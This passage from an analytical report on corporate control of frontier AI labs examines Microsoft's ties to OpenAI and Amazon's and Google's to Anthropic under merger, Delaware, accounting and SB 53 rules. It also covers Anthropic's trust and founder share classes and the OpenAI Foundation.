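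Some evidence suggests that Microsoft did have factual control of OpenAI. Its compute decisions affected what OpenAI could sell, and one of OpenAI's proposed collaborations did not go ahead in 2023 after OpenAI approached Microsoft. The withheld passages might also show that Microsoft determined OpenAI's policy on some matters. On the public evidence, though, Microsoft could probably block or delay much of what OpenAI wanted to do in 2023 but could not decide what OpenAI did. Microsoft therefore more likely never had factual control than had it and lost it, but the 2025 contract changes are only weak evidence for this.

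Vaithyanathan points out that evidence of new suppliers kept the partnership outside merger law. This could give companies a reason to loosen their contracts during an investigation and tighten them afterwards. There is no published evidence that Microsoft changed its terms for this reason. OpenAI's rising demand for compute is a simpler explanation, and the companies loosened their contracts further in October 2025 and April 2026, after the inquiry closed.

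If an investigation leads a company to give up exclusivity, customers and rival suppliers benefit sooner than they would from a court order. But the company has made no promise to the regulator. If Microsoft later tightened the terms, the CMA could review the change under merger law only if the new terms gave Microsoft factual control.

### Dependence without exclusive contracts

A lab can depend on a supplier without agreeing to use it exclusively. In BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), the lawyer Richard Werner contrasts OpenAI's contractual ties to Microsoft with Anthropic's technical ties to Amazon. Moving a model to other chips takes considerable engineering effort and may make it perform worse. Companies can renegotiate a contract, but they would still have to adapt the software to the new chips.

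Werner published his article on 23 April 2026, and four days later Microsoft and OpenAI ended most of the exclusivity he described. That supports his point about contracts. His point about Anthropic needs more qualification, because Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. This takes more engineering time but lets it shift some work if one supplier raises prices. Werner himself calls Anthropic's position "managed dependence".

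Amazon's partnership with Anthropic now includes all the elements in the EU's example: a supply contract that runs to 2036, a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers compute, and Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic. But Amazon's shares carry no ordinary votes, and Anthropic has other suppliers and far more cash than the facility would provide. The EU test requires that Amazon be able to decide Anthropic's commercial strategy, and nothing in the public terms suggests that it can.

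The UK test is easier to meet, and Anthropic is probably no longer too small for it to apply. If just 2% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from the UK, that would be $326 million, several times the £70 million threshold that applied in 2024.

The CMA would still have to find a new event, and its 2024 decisions affect how easily it could do so. If Amazon already had material influence in September 2024, the time for reviewing it has passed, and only a rise to factual control would count as a new event. The CMA never decided whether Amazon had that influence, so Amazon could argue, as Microsoft did, that its influence is old. Google would find this harder to argue, because the CMA found in November 2024 that Google had no material influence. Anything that has given Google such influence since then would be a new event.

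Google has invested about $30 billion more in Anthropic since early 2025, including about $10 billion at the IPO in November 2026. The new shares carry no ordinary votes and the compute contract is not exclusive, so under the CMA's 2024 approach the shares and contract probably did not give Google material influence. If the CMA thought the IPO purchase gave it that influence, the CMA would ordinarily have until about March 2027 to open an in-depth investigation.

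## Whether control should mean the same for governance and for antitrust

Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock but cannot vote for any of its directors, while a trust with no claim on Anthropic's profits can elect four of the seven. Merger and tax officials mostly look for investors who have more power over a company than their votes give them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, they would also find people with little or no money at stake who hold power by special right, so the word "control" has to cover both groups.

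### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. According to Anthropic, the trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but carries no dividends and no vote on general matters. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger thezvi thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

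Anthropic's seven co-founders control the other special share through a company called Founder LLC. This Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. It would carry 1,004 votes if there were 1,000 Class A shares, and 2,008 if there were 2,000. Those votes decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that two of those seats belong to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president.

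Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can usually decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a 60–40 split among ordinary stockholders would stay 60–40 overall.

The founders also own ordinary stock. The holdings listed by Financial Express total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and stock awards. That is roughly 13% of the company, worth $141 billion at the IPO price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of it. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did that, they would own about a quarter of 1% of Anthropic but cast most of the votes.

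The trust's power is less direct than its right to elect a board majority suggests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to elect directors willing to do so. In early October 2026 it had also left one of its four seats empty. The board was split three to three, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust therefore had much less control than it would have had with all four seats filled.

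Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust, an outside body that is supposed to check management, can elect most of the board. Controlled companies need not follow some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. According to KSL, Anthropic uses this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, although its board has an independent majority and its audit and pay committees are fully independent.

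### How the special shares can end

A founder can lose a place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or giving cause for removal. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

After that, Class A holders would decide general matters and elect three directors. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, so someone who bought most of the Class A shares could replace those three directors only gradually. The trust would still choose the other four.

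The Class T share has no expiry date. Before the IPO, converting it to ordinary stock required consent from the trust and from supermajorities of several classes of stock. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Loops infers that this mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was still private in early October.

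thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, the trust controls the board only while it has the support of the founders or the employees. The Class E shares expire with the Class F share, so the trust would become harder to overrule as the founders left. Amazon and Google would have no say either way, except where the law gives Class N stock a vote.

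### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI's business and remove them at any time. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it also has a large financial stake, about 26% when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI valued that stake at roughly $130 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. Without new shares, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. The warrant gives the Foundation, which is responsible for OpenAI's mission, a reason to want a very high share price, but a payment so far away is a weak reason to release a particular model early.

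The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and OpenAI needed both of them not to oppose the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the commitments that OpenAI had made:

- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the directors of the business.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns.
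- A committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards, and can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may attend the business's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must be people who are not on the business's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

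The fifth commitment sets a low standard, because if all but two of the Foundation's directors also run the business, most of the board is supervising its own work.

Some people object to giving anyone control that others cannot easily take away. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, an independent board kept authority over the company's social mission. In Fortune (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried complains that the board's members could do as they liked, however much it cost Unilever. The article compares this with OpenAI before 2025, when its non-profit board controlled a business in which others had invested.

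This objection applies more to Anthropic's trust than to the Foundation, which loses money when OpenAI's value falls. Such boards can also do less than it implies. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they soon took him back under pressure from staff.

### What these holders owe other stockholders

The trust is probably a controlling stockholder under section 144 of the Delaware Code. Founder LLC may be one too, since it has more than a third of the votes and its members include the chief executive and the president. Anthropic could therefore have two controlling stockholders that disagree.

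A duty of loyalty fits the founders better than it fits the trust. If Anthropic bought a start-up owned by one of its founders, the other stockholders would have good reason to ask whether the price was fair. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they would rarely face that kind of conflict.

Suppose instead that the trust replaces three directors to delay a new model, and Anthropic's shares fall by 5%, or about $55 billion. In *Sears Hometown* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a controller who uses its votes to change how a company is run must not harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence. The 2025 statute ruled out money damages against controlling stockholders for carelessness. To win damages, stockholders would probably have to show that the trustees acted in bad faith or for their own benefit. A trustee who also advised a competitor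 would be at much greater risk of liability than one who was too cautious.

Anthropic's directors have a separate duty to weigh its public purpose, because it is a public benefit corporation. Only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, so members of the public who think Anthropic is neglecting safety cannot. At a listed company, stockholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the IPO price, $2 million buys about 24,000 Anthropic shares. Delaware's rule does not require the shares to carry votes, so Amazon and Google could apparently sue. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can also act, because a charity controls the business.

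### What investors' contracts could do to a safety mission

A trust that elects most of a lab's directors can still be unable to make the decision that matters most to it. Suppose its directors want to delay a model's release by six months and the chief executive refuses. If an investor can veto the choice of chief executive, the directors can't appoint a replacement without the investor's consent. If the investor also has a veto over the release schedule, the directors can't order the delay without that consent either.

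Conditional funding leaves the directors free to decide, but a delay can cost the lab an investor's next payment as well as sales. A board with plenty of cash might accept that loss, while one that needs the money for next year's compute might persuade itself that the model is safe enough.

Anthropic's public terms don't give Amazon or Google a veto of this kind. Anthropic's spending commitments are probably a bigger constraint than any revenue targets Google may set. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the commitments at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and took in about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter.

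It could therefore stop all sales for three months and still pay its bills. After a year without sales, it would have about $62 billion left before subtracting staff pay, and the trustees might have to choose between the mission and the company's survival. Competition also limits the trustees. According to thezvi, Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's mission already affects what it sells. The company says it has chosen not to build image and video generators so that it can use its compute for research and safety priorities, and it limited access to a model that was especially capable at cybersecurity. But these are Anthropic's own explanations, and a company might decide against image generators for purely commercial reasons.

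### How accountants define control

Under US accounting rules, an investor that controls a company consolidates it, adding all of the company's revenue, costs and debts to its own. An investor with only "significant influence" uses the equity method and records its share of the company's profit or loss. The rules presume that an investor has significant influence if it holds at least 20% of the voting stock, and that it doesn't if it holds less, unless other evidence shows otherwise. Evidence of influence includes board seats, a part in policy decisions, large transactions between the two companies and technological dependence.

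Suppose a cloud company owns 27% of a lab that has $15 billion of revenue, loses $10 billion and owes $20 billion. The lab spends $8 billion on the cloud company's services.

| | Equity method | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue added to the cloud company's | None | $15 billion |
| Lab's debts added | None | $20 billion |
| Loss that falls on the cloud company's own stockholders | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion, after $7.3 billion goes to the lab's other owners |
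| The $8 billion of cloud sales | Counts as revenue | Disappears, because the group is selling to itself |

The loss to stockholders is the same under both methods. The important difference is in the cloud sales, the circular spending that worried the FTC's staff. A cloud company that funds its own customers appears to grow faster if it doesn't have to consolidate them.

Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI. In the quarter to September 2025, its share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. By using this method, Microsoft treats itself as having significant influence over OpenAI but not control, which is close to what it told the CMA. Amazon treats its stake in Anthropic differently. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026, whereas under the equity method it would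 have recorded a share of Anthropic's results.

A further test applies to companies in which votes don't show who is in charge. American accounting standard-setters wrote it after the collapse of Enron, which had kept debts off its books by putting them in partnerships. Under the present version, an investor must consolidate such a company, called a variable interest entity, if the investor has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the company's economic performance and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains.

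Microsoft had a right to a share of OpenAI's profits in 2023 but probably did not have the power to direct the company, because OpenAI chose its own research and products. Anthropic's trust may have the power to direct Anthropic, but it certainly has no share in the profits. The OpenAI Foundation probably has both at OpenAI. Competition officials do not require both to find control, because a company can damage a rival without sharing in the rival's profits.

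### Affiliates in the frontier AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended this year, is much the same and takes effect in January 2027.

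OpenAI and Anthropic each have far more than $500 million of revenue, so whether Microsoft or Amazon is an affiliate makes no difference to them, but affiliation could matter a great deal to a new lab. Suppose a start-up with $30 million of revenue trains a very large model with a cloud company's money. The cloud company owns no shares in the start-up but approves its budget and chooses its chief executive. If that is control, the cloud company's revenue is added to the start-up's, and the start-up must publish a plan. If control requires votes, the start-up avoids the duty, although its model could be as dangerous as a much larger company's.

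The California statute does not define control, but its definition of an affiliate closely follows a federal securities rule. That rule defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise". A court might well adopt that meaning. It would cover the cloud company in the example but probably not Microsoft, which could influence OpenAI's policies but did not direct them.

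### One definition or several

The main argument for a single definition is that companies should not be able to claim or deny control as it suits them. For example, a cloud company could tell a tax authority that it directs a lab, to justify a transfer price, and tell a merger authority that the lab is independent. With one definition, what the company told either authority would bind it before the other. Companies would also need less legal advice, and a ruling in one field would help clarify the law in the others.

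OpenAI's changing description of Microsoft's influence does little to support this argument, because OpenAI gave both versions to the CMA and both concerned the same test. Microsoft has been more consistent than critics might expect, admitting influence but denying control both in its financial accounts and to the CMA.

Authorities could deal with inconsistent claims more directly by requiring a company to hand over what it has told other authorities about the same partnership. The FTC asked for this in its 2024 study. Officials could then compare the company's accounts, tax filings and merger papers without needing all three to use the same test.

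The case for several definitions is that mistakes cost different amounts in different fields.

| Purpose | If officials wrongly find control | If they wrongly miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Merger review | A lab waits months for money it needs | An investor may weaken a rival without any review |
| Duties to stockholders | Suppliers face lawsuits for driving a hard bargain, and charge labs more | Stockholders cannot challenge an unfair contract with the controller |
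| Company accounts | A company's sales and debts look larger than they are | Debts stay off its books, and sales to itself count as revenue |
| Frontier AI laws | A small lab publishes a safety plan it did not owe | A lab with rich backers publishes no plan |

The last kind of mistake does little harm in one direction and possibly a great deal in the other, so a broad definition of control makes sense there. Duties to stockholders need a narrower definition, so that suppliers can still bargain in their own interest. Merger review falls between them. A quick first look does little harm, and officials can drop a case that raises no concern.

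Anthropic's trust shows how badly a single test of control could fit. If power over the board were enough for every purpose, the trust would have to consolidate in its accounts a company worth more than $1 trillion in which it has no financial interest. Merger officials would have little reason to care about its control, because the trust sells nothing and competes with nobody. If the test instead required both power and a financial stake, stockholders would lose any claim against the trust, and a supplier with a domination agreement but no shares would escape merger review.

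Having several definitions of control does not guarantee that one will apply. Amazon lacks ordinary votes, which takes it outside both the Delaware and the US premerger definitions and probably means it isn't an affiliate under SB 53 either. Its lawyers therefore did not need to exploit differences between these tests.

There is reason to look closely at rules that depend only on votes, but not to replace every rule with one broad definition of control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act can already apply to Amazon's purchases of non-voting stock if they weaken competition. Calling Amazon a controller would give it a duty of loyalty to Anthropic's other stockholders, but that duty would not protect customers from higher prices if the two companies competed less.
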